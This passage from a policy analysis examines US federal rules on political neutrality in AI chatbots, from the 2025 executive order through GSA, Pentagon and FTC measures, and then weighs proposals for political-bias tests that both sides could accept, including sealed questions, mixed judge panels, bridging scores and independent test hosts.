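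The word "intentionally" also makes compliance hard to measure, because a test of a model's answers can't show what its developer intended. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that Americans of both parties saw most chatbots as left-leaning, but a model can pick up a lean from its training text without anyone choosing it. The exception for visible judgments is also puzzling, because a company that openly advertised a conservative or progressive chatbot would be hiding nothing, but its product would hardly be nonpartisan.

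The order names only one dogma, DEI, and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among its concepts. Many liberals think these terms describe real things that researchers have measured. To them, treating these concepts as dogma is itself a political judgment of the kind the order bans.

### What vendors must tell agencies

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money. Its director issued the instructions on 11 December as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

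An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use justifies it. For example, it might ask for the system prompt, or whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign law. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations and an explanation of the method, such as Vought's example of "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics".

That describes Anthropic's Paired Prompts, which had come out four weeks earlier. But Vought did not name Anthropic, set a pass mark or promise that a good score would be enough. Bias evaluations are on the optional list, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure their models' political bias.

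Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. This is a serious weakness when tests disagree so much, because each vendor has an incentive to submit whichever test makes its model look best. Anthropic could cite Claude's high scores on its own test, while a rival could cite the Post's less flattering results.

Agencies must write the requirements into contracts in a way that lets them terminate for default only if the vendor refuses to correct a problem, so a biased answer does not automatically end a vendor's contract. If an agency does terminate for this reason, the executive order requires the vendor to pay the cost of removing its model.

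The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its principles to them. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its instructions in May.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so the wording of those contracts affects many vendors. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, GSA circulated a draft AI clause in January 2026, a second draft in March and a formal proposal in June.

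The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond OMB's memo. It let the government test a vendor's product at any time with "its own benchmarks" for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and required the vendor to supply tools for automated testing. The government did not have to reveal its questions or methods. If it found a problem, it could suspend use of the product until the vendor fixed it.

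Keeping a test secret prevents vendors from training for its specific questions. Phan and colleagues found that a little training can raise a model's score on Anthropic's public test. But when a vendor fails a secret test, neither it nor the public can check whether the questions were slanted or the grader made a mistake. Since neutrality is a contested value, vendors that fail would then have little reason to accept the result.

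The June version kept the neutrality requirement. It banned embedding partisan judgments through "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts and other methods, according to the law firm Venable (2026). It drew more than 75 comments, many from companies that sell products built on another developer's model and can't control how that model is trained. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, wrote that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The data company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, objected that publishers of open models might have no dealings with the government and so could not comply (Will, 2026, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,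 comments show*).

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA relaxed much of this in the version it issued around 1 October, which drops the ban on partisan judgments. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that gives accurate, objective answers to factual questions and acknowledges uncertainty. The policy therefore still requires truth-seeking but has dropped most of the neutrality requirement. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order's value, which would be $1 million on a $4 million order.

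However, GSA kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and widened its power to suspend a model. In June it could suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, and now it can suspend one "at any time". Vendors have an easier promise to keep, but less protection if an official dislikes their product.

The clause became mandatory on 19 October and remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal regulation. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" and said they showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement was. But Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, notes that GSA can still ask for documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer lists those principles. A vendor would have to look them up in the executive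 order to learn what it should have tested.

### The Pentagon's guidance

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, at first planned its own measure. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to create "benchmarks for model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a main criterion for buying AI. R Street's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who called this deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". A legal commentary, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, objected that the memo did not define "model objectivity".

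The guidance that followed on 20 October takes a different approach. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase. They cover which documents to request, what to tell bidders and what to put in the contract. Compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory, but officials have considerable freedom to decide what evidence of it to accept. Harper mentions no benchmark.

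| Rule | What a vendor must show | Who tests, and how | What a failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | That its model follows both principles; disclosure can help show neutrality | Left to later guidance | Termination after time to fix the problem, plus removal costs |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Four basic items, and more if the agency asks | The vendor, by a method it chooses | Termination if it refuses to correct a problem |
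| GSA clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts towards factual answers; documents on request | The government may run automated tests of its choice | Suspension at any time; removal costs up to 25% of the order |
| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | Documents that officials select from a template | Officials judge whether the vendor's information is sufficient | Depends on the terms of the contract |

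The executive order, OMB's memo and GSA's March draft do not endorse a particular test. Press accounts of the October clause and the Pentagon's guidance do not mention one either.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Procurement rules apply only to companies that sell to the government. The FTC, which NewsGuard is suing, has proposed a theory that would also cover chatbots for the general public. It published its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July.

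The FTC's theory rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC argues that people expect a chatbot to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal misleads its customers, even if it never makes a false statement about the product.

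A company could avoid this charge by being open about its aims. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the relevant passage, which requires the company to make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those its customers would expect. The charge might apply even to even-handedness. If a company trained its chatbot to present a weak argument about tariffs as respectfully as a strong one, a critic could say the company was steering it away from accuracy. Anthropic would have a defence against that criticism because it publishes its aims.

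The FTC also wants to use the theory against state laws. Colorado's original AI law required companies to avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse outcomes for one group, even if unintended. The FTC argues that a company might distort a model's answers to comply, that the distortion would deceive consumers, and that federal law would then override the state's. In its announcement, the FTC described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

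The first step is weak because the law would conflict with the FTC Act only if compliance required deception, and a developer could reduce discrimination by a hiring tool without making it state anything false. Colorado had also replaced the law before the FTC acted. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* explains that the new version measures bias by existing civil rights laws. The FTC still objects to the new version because it can make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers (PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026).

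Comments closed on 31 July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version would have limited legal force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*. But companies would learn from it what the FTC might investigate, and NewsGuard's experience suggests that an investigation can be expensive even if it ends without a penalty.

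### Whether the government should judge neutrality

The best argument for the procurement rules is that taxpayers pay for these products. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise evidence or answer the public has good reason to avoid one that slants its answers. The executive order acknowledges that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market, and presents its rules as a buyer's requirements. Concern about slant is also reasonable, because the outside tests mostly found a lean to the left, though their estimates of its size differed.

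Disclosure is the most defensible part of the rules. If vendors publish their system prompts and test results, people who disagree about neutrality can apply their own standards to the same information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has criticised the rules, but its legal director, Corynne McSherry, told Will that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

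McSherry objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which she said "could mean very different things to different people". An official could apply it to an accurate but unwelcome answer, such as a chatbot's statement that Americans paid for the tariffs. That official would work for the president who imposed them. A future Democratic administration would have the same conflict of interest over its own policies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thinks the October clause leaves less room for such abuse than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

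The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, warned that the executive order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Companies may not want to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else, so a federal requirement could also change what the public sees. How likely this is depends on how much a company needs federal contracts and whether it can meet the requirement with a different system prompt.

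The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle for the FTC than for procurement officials, because the government has more freedom to choose the speech it buys than to regulate the speech of others. EFF (2026) argues that the FTC's proposal would make the agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make the problem worse. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, points out that the Supreme Court has given video games full First Amendment protection, and that the FTC did not identify a single deceived consumer. But the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the amendment protects some uses of AI but not others. A chatbot's essay on abortion is much closer to protected speech than a false claim in an advertisement for the chatbot.

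The FTC's defenders can reply that it would ask companies only to be honest about their aims. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the think tank FDD, treats the integrity of AI as a consumer protection issue because people rely on AI for financial, legal and medical help. This argument is persuasive when a company promises one thing and secretly does another. It is less persuasive for political answers, because the FTC would first have to decide which answers are undistorted.

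One of the FTC's examples could also cause trouble for the administration. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that the agency is concerned about companies that change a model's answers in response to political pressure. A company that quietly made its chatbot more conservative to win federal contracts might fit that description.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

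In 2026 officials called Anthropic "woke", although it had published even-handedness scores of about 95% for Claude. Their dispute was about what the Pentagon could use Claude for, so a high score could not have settled it.

Hegseth's January memo also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to accept similar terms, and Anthropic objected. The president and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and the administration told agencies to stop using its products, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* adds that GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes. These measures were in place when GSA published its draft clause in March 2026.

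GSA's draft treated use and neutrality as separate obligations. One paragraph required vendors to license their models for any lawful government purpose and barred the models from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". Another required neutral answers. A company could meet either requirement and break the other. For example, a company could prohibit some military uses even though its chatbot wrote equally good speeches for and against tariffs. Another company's chatbot could do anything the Pentagon wanted but give answers that strongly favored the left.

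Hegseth tended to combine the two. LexBlog reports that the Pentagon's idea of "responsible AI" excludes both "ideological 'tuning'" and any limits on use beyond those set by law. In a speech that month, he said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Someone who regards a company's ethical limits as a kind of ideology might sincerely call the company woke, even if its chatbot writes fairly about abortion or taxes. But the executive order's neutrality principle is about a model's answers. OMB tells agencies to ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, so having such limits cannot in itself breach the principle.

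The dispute is therefore little evidence of whether officials would accept Anthropic's test, because they could object to the company's contract terms without disputing the test's scores. But it does give other vendors a reason to worry about whether the government would judge neutrality fairly. A vendor that had quarrelled with officials over something else might doubt that a finding of "unsolicited ideological content" was based only on its model's answers.

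## Proposals for a test that both sides would accept

Researchers, a start-up and a fact-checking charity have proposed better ways to test chatbots for political bias. Their proposals cover which questions to ask, who judges the answers, how to score them and who runs the test. Most are still plans or small trials, and nobody seems to have combined them into one working test.

### Public questions and sealed questions

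A public test lets critics check its results. Because the questions and instructions for The Washington Post's experiment were available, *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias* could rerun it and show how much the 30-word limit mattered.

Companies can also train for a public test, and the experiment by Phan and colleagues shows that this takes little effort. They had AI judges score a small model's answers and turned the scores into rewards. On prompts that tested tone, an answer rated balanced earned 4 points and a heavily slanted one earned 1. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the model lost 4 points for the worst answers. After training on about 1,000 such prompts, the model did far better on Anthropic's test than on the researchers' own measure of tone.

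Such training isn't necessarily cheating, since a company that teaches its chatbot to treat both sides alike is doing what the test is supposed to encourage. But it's hard to tell whether the chatbot has improved in general or only on the test questions. A tester could publish 1,000 of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs and write 350 new ones to keep sealed. A chatbot that scored 98% on the public pairs and 97% on the sealed ones would probably have improved. If it scored 80% on the sealed ones, the company had probably trained it for the published questions. After a year, the tester could release the sealed pairs, with the answers and grades, and write replacements. Forum AI already adds new prompts to NewsBench continuously, though it does so because the news keeps changing.

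Secrecy reduces trust in the test somewhat. Outsiders can't check whether the sealed questions are slanted until the release date, and by then a company might have lost a contract because of them. Conservative and liberal reviewers could inspect the questions in the meantime, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewers. The questions could also leak, because a company receives every question that a tester sends to its chatbot and could search its records for them.

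The advantage of a fixed set of questions is that it reveals changes over time. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact puts the same questions to leading models every day, as it describes in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. It published its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for doing this on a much larger scale. Their system, AI Watchman, queries models weekly on hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill to restrict abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion, and refusals were back to normal a week later. The researchers accept that this doesn't prove the debate caused the change, but a company's one-time test before release would have missed it.

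This kind of monitoring is expensive. A chatbot's answers to the same question vary, so Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. At 20 repeats, Anthropic's 2,700 prompts would produce 54,000 answers to grade per model in every round.

### Who should judge the answers

Politically mixed panels could replace a company's own grader, but AllSides and Ad Fontes chose their panels themselves, and Ad Fontes's panel did little to satisfy conservative critics. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andy Hall proposes asking a representative sample of Americans instead, and including their ratings in the documents that companies publish about each model. Forum AI relies on experts, and its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* calls the choice of experts "arguably the most consequential" part of designing an evaluation. An economist is better placed than a member of the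 public to check a claim about who paid for tariffs, but only conservatives can say whether an answer represents their view fairly.

Another proposal keeps AI graders but picks ones with different political leanings. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four models to compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's xAI generated with Grok. The graders were Claude, which leans left of centre in most earlier research; Grok, whose leaning differs between studies; DeepSeek, a Chinese model; and Mistral, a European one. Each model rated both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians, using a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor".

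All four graders found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, even Grok, which was grading its own model family's work. Grok's gap was small, with an average bias of 0.42 for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2. The graders differed far more in strictness, with Claude calling 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, though their ratings were within one point of each other on 88%.

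The panel therefore produced a fairly dependable ranking but no dependable pass mark. An encyclopedia or chatbot could pass with DeepSeek as the grader and fail with Claude. Averaging the grades would hide this disagreement, so testers using such a panel would do better to publish each grader's results separately.

Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the grades with human judgments, and their panel was less varied than it looks, since research they cite puts most leading models, including DeepSeek, on the economic left. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a study of questions on which people have reached no consensus, found that AI judges strongly favour the side they already prefer. Using different graders can cancel out such preferences only if the graders lean in different directions. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of chatbots as sources of political information, takes the majority verdict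 of three small judge models from different families than the models under test. This prevents a model from grading itself, but if two of the three judges share a slant, the majority will share it too.

### Rewarding answers that both sides approve

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wants to apply bridging to chatbot answers. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he proposes surveying people on each side of an issue about whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, then choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. He calls this maximum equal approval.

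Suppose a user asks whether the 2025 tariffs were good for the country, and equal numbers of liberals and conservatives judge three answers. The percentages are invented.

| Answer | Liberals who approve | Conservatives who approve | Average | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Americans paid most of the cost, so the tariffs were a mistake | 95% | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| B. Americans paid most of the cost, and here are the arguments over whether it was worth paying | 62% | 60% | 61% | 60% |
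| C. People disagree about tariffs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Answer A has the highest average because so many liberals approve of it. Answer B wins under bridging because at least 60% of each side approve of it. The average would be even more misleading if the group of judges were unbalanced. If 70% of them were liberals, A's average would rise to 77% and B's would stay at about 61%, but the approval figures for each side would not change.

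Stray and colleagues later gave the idea a formal definition with two steps. A tester first discards any answer that another answer beats with both groups, which removes C. The tester then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the groups. The gap is 60 points for A and 2 for B, so the tester picks B. Without the first step, C would win because both sides dislike it equally.

The researchers defend the definition by arguing that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose rules without knowing their own position in society. Stray considered a simpler goal, a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind, and rejected it because such a chatbot would have to hide good evidence or even lie.

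Some evidence suggests that bridging can work for AI. Stray and colleagues found that AI answers could win high approval from both sides on all 20 issues they studied. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters on the left, in the middle and on the right all gave AI-written Community Notes more positive ratings than human-written ones. But a note usually corrects one claim and gives a source, so it is easier to agree on than an answer about whether abortion should be legal.

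People can't rate millions of answers either. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests training a model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, then using those predictions to calculate a bridging score for training AI writers. A chatbot company could do the same with its answers. But an AI model would again be judging in place of the public, and Hall's research found that models' judgments of slant often differ from Americans' judgments.

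### Several scores instead of one

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that even the political middle is a position, and that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can be sure of a developer's intentions or foresee all the effects of an answer, so nobody could confirm that a chatbot was perfectly neutral. But the researchers borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. Applied to the tariff question, these would look roughly as follows:

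| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives the current tariff rate and stops | The user may be frustrated, or take the fact as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels its slant | A labelled slant can still sway people |
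| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same answer | It can't adapt to what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | It may harden the views people already hold |
| System transparency | The company publishes the chatbot's overall slant | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different slants | The answers conflict, and some chatbots may spread misinformation |

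Measuring how close a chatbot is to neutral is hard because no neutral point exists. People can still agree that one chatbot is more neutral than another in a particular respect, such as whether it refuses requests from the left and the right equally often.

The approximations also conflict. Törnberg and Schimmel found that chatbots gave more Republican answers to people who introduced themselves as Republicans. That behaviour comes close to reflective neutrality but fails uniform neutrality, so a single score would have to count it as either a success or a fault. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a summary of the paper for policymakers, calls for research into which approximations users value.

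Fisher and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a "Political Nutrition Label". It would report a chatbot's slant on economic and social questions separately, and perhaps its attitude to the establishment. It would also describe the training data and the people who built and evaluated the model. The researchers leave open who should decide what goes on the label. NewsGuard also calls its reports Nutrition Labels, and it has been accused of bias despite the detail in them.

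NewsBench, which reports separate scores, gave Claude the best average score for the quality of its sources but one of the worst for factual errors. A combined score could have hidden both results. Full Fact plans to score models on five dimensions: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

Journalists will usually want one number. The NewsBench result that spread furthest was its combined figure for flawed election answers. A tester who must produce an overall figure can at least reduce how much a strong result hides a weak one. *Polistemics* does this with a geometric mean. A chatbot that scored 100% in one area and 36% in another would have an ordinary average of 68%, but a geometric mean of 60% (the square root of 1.00 × 0.36).

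### Who would run the test

Axios reported that Anthropic has encouraged others to use its test, Paired Prompts, and to develop their own. Anthropic does not appear to have offered to give up control of the test, and no outside body seems to have publicly volunteered to run it.

Forum AI, which presents itself as the independent alternative, has come closest to offering to be a general host. Its experts include Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, the Republican who attacked Facebook over its suspension of Trump. But Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems, and that some of its experts are paid and others own part of it. Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company. NewsBench's first results covered four of Perplexity's competitors but not Perplexity.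 That selection may reflect which chatbots are most popular, but a host that wants to avoid suspicion of favoritism would not take investment from funds tied to AI companies.

Full Fact is a charity, so it has fewer commercial conflicts, and it promises to publish its results in full. However, many American conservatives distrust fact-checkers and may distrust a British one too. Meta's Oversight Board has offered to work for AI companies too, but it can't change its charter without Meta's consent.

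The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) has the most developed plan for funding. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support a pool of accredited auditors, and a federal clearinghouse would assign the auditors to companies. No company could choose a lenient auditor or stop paying a strict one. The auditors would be more independent of the companies than IPSO is of the newspapers that fund it, although a company could still refuse to join.

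The plan covers AI audits in general, and its comparison with car crash tests works less well for politics. Almost everyone agrees that a car should protect its passengers, but people disagree about what counts as a fair answer on immigration. Government oversight would also be a bigger problem, because an administration would supervise the body that picks the judges of what chatbots say about that administration's policies. The plan warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence.

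Metaxa and Engler would rely more on foundations and universities, with a federal research programme under a future president. They also want a law to protect researchers from lawsuits by AI companies. Foundation money would limit the companies' influence, as it limited news organisations' influence over the National News Council, though the council never gained much support from the organisations it judged. Metaxa and Engler call Trump's order on "woke AI" harmful, and they question whether neutrality serves the public when misinformation is more common on the right. They may be correct, but these views would give conservatives an easy reason to reject a monitor run by Metaxa and Engler.

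Hall suggests limiting outside organisations to certifying testing methods and verifying what companies say about their models. Each company would decide when its chatbot should stay neutral and when it should state a conclusion. Britain's Press Recognition Panel similarly checks a regulator's procedures without judging articles. People with different ideas of fairness could probably agree on such a body more easily, but it would not give them a shared standard.

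Any host would need to give companies a right of reply. Before publishing the pairs a chatbot had failed, it could send them to the company, then print the company's response and have new judges of mixed politics regrade any disputed pairs. The host would also need a fair way to revise the topics, because a test with many questions on immigration and few on taxes could favour one party. Each side could nominate topics on a fixed timetable, though the host would still have to decide who speaks for each side. The host could also publish its reasons for adding or dropping topics.

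### What a better test could still get wrong

Both sides can approve of a false answer. Suppose the tariff example had a fourth answer, D, which said that Americans and foreign exporters split the cost about evenly. Conservatives might like the claim that foreigners paid a large share, and liberals might like the claim that Americans did. If 68% of liberals and 66% of conservatives approved of D, it would beat B with both groups and the tester would discard B, even though the New York Fed's estimate shows that D is wrong.

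Stray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting their definition to questions of value. A separate accuracy score would also catch answer D. But accuracy scores can also be politically unequal. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, so some conservatives might reject the accuracy score for the same reason they rejected NewsGuard.

Balancing a test between two parties also leaves out everyone else. Vlahos and colleagues rated politicians' parties on nine dimensions and found patterns that a single left-right scale would have obscured. Grokipedia was more positive about the economic right and more negative about supporters of LGBT equality, but it also favoured politicians whose parties were committed to democratic pluralism. The formula for maximum equal approval can include more than two sides, but each new group makes agreement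 harder, and small groups may supply too few ratings. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X limits its model to one axis of disagreement to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, and expects to add more axes as its data grow.

Other countries need more than a translation of an American test. Amayuelas and colleagues found that a model's even-handedness changes with the language of the prompt. Metaxa and Engler report that chatbots tend to favour the regime more when people write in the languages of countries with less press freedom. In a one-party state, a tester might have no safe way to survey the opposition, so approval from "both sides" would mean little. Fisher and colleagues recommend separate labels for different countries and languages, which is sensible but would multiply the cost.

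Finally, a score that people trust would give interested parties a reason to try to influence it. If it affected government contracts, politicians might press for friendlier judges or topics, and companies might fund a host they expected to be lenient. Bridging would also tempt ordinary partisans to withhold approval from balanced answers. If conservatives stopped approving of any answer that gave the liberal case equal space, approval of answer B might fall to 25% among conservatives and stay at 62% among liberals. An answer that leaned right, with 42% approval from liberals and 45% from conservatives, would then have the smallest gap and be rated "neutral". Liberals could use the same tactic. The less willing a side was to hear its opponents, the more the neutral answer would move towards that side's views, and a host could not easily tell a coordinated campaign from sincere disapproval.
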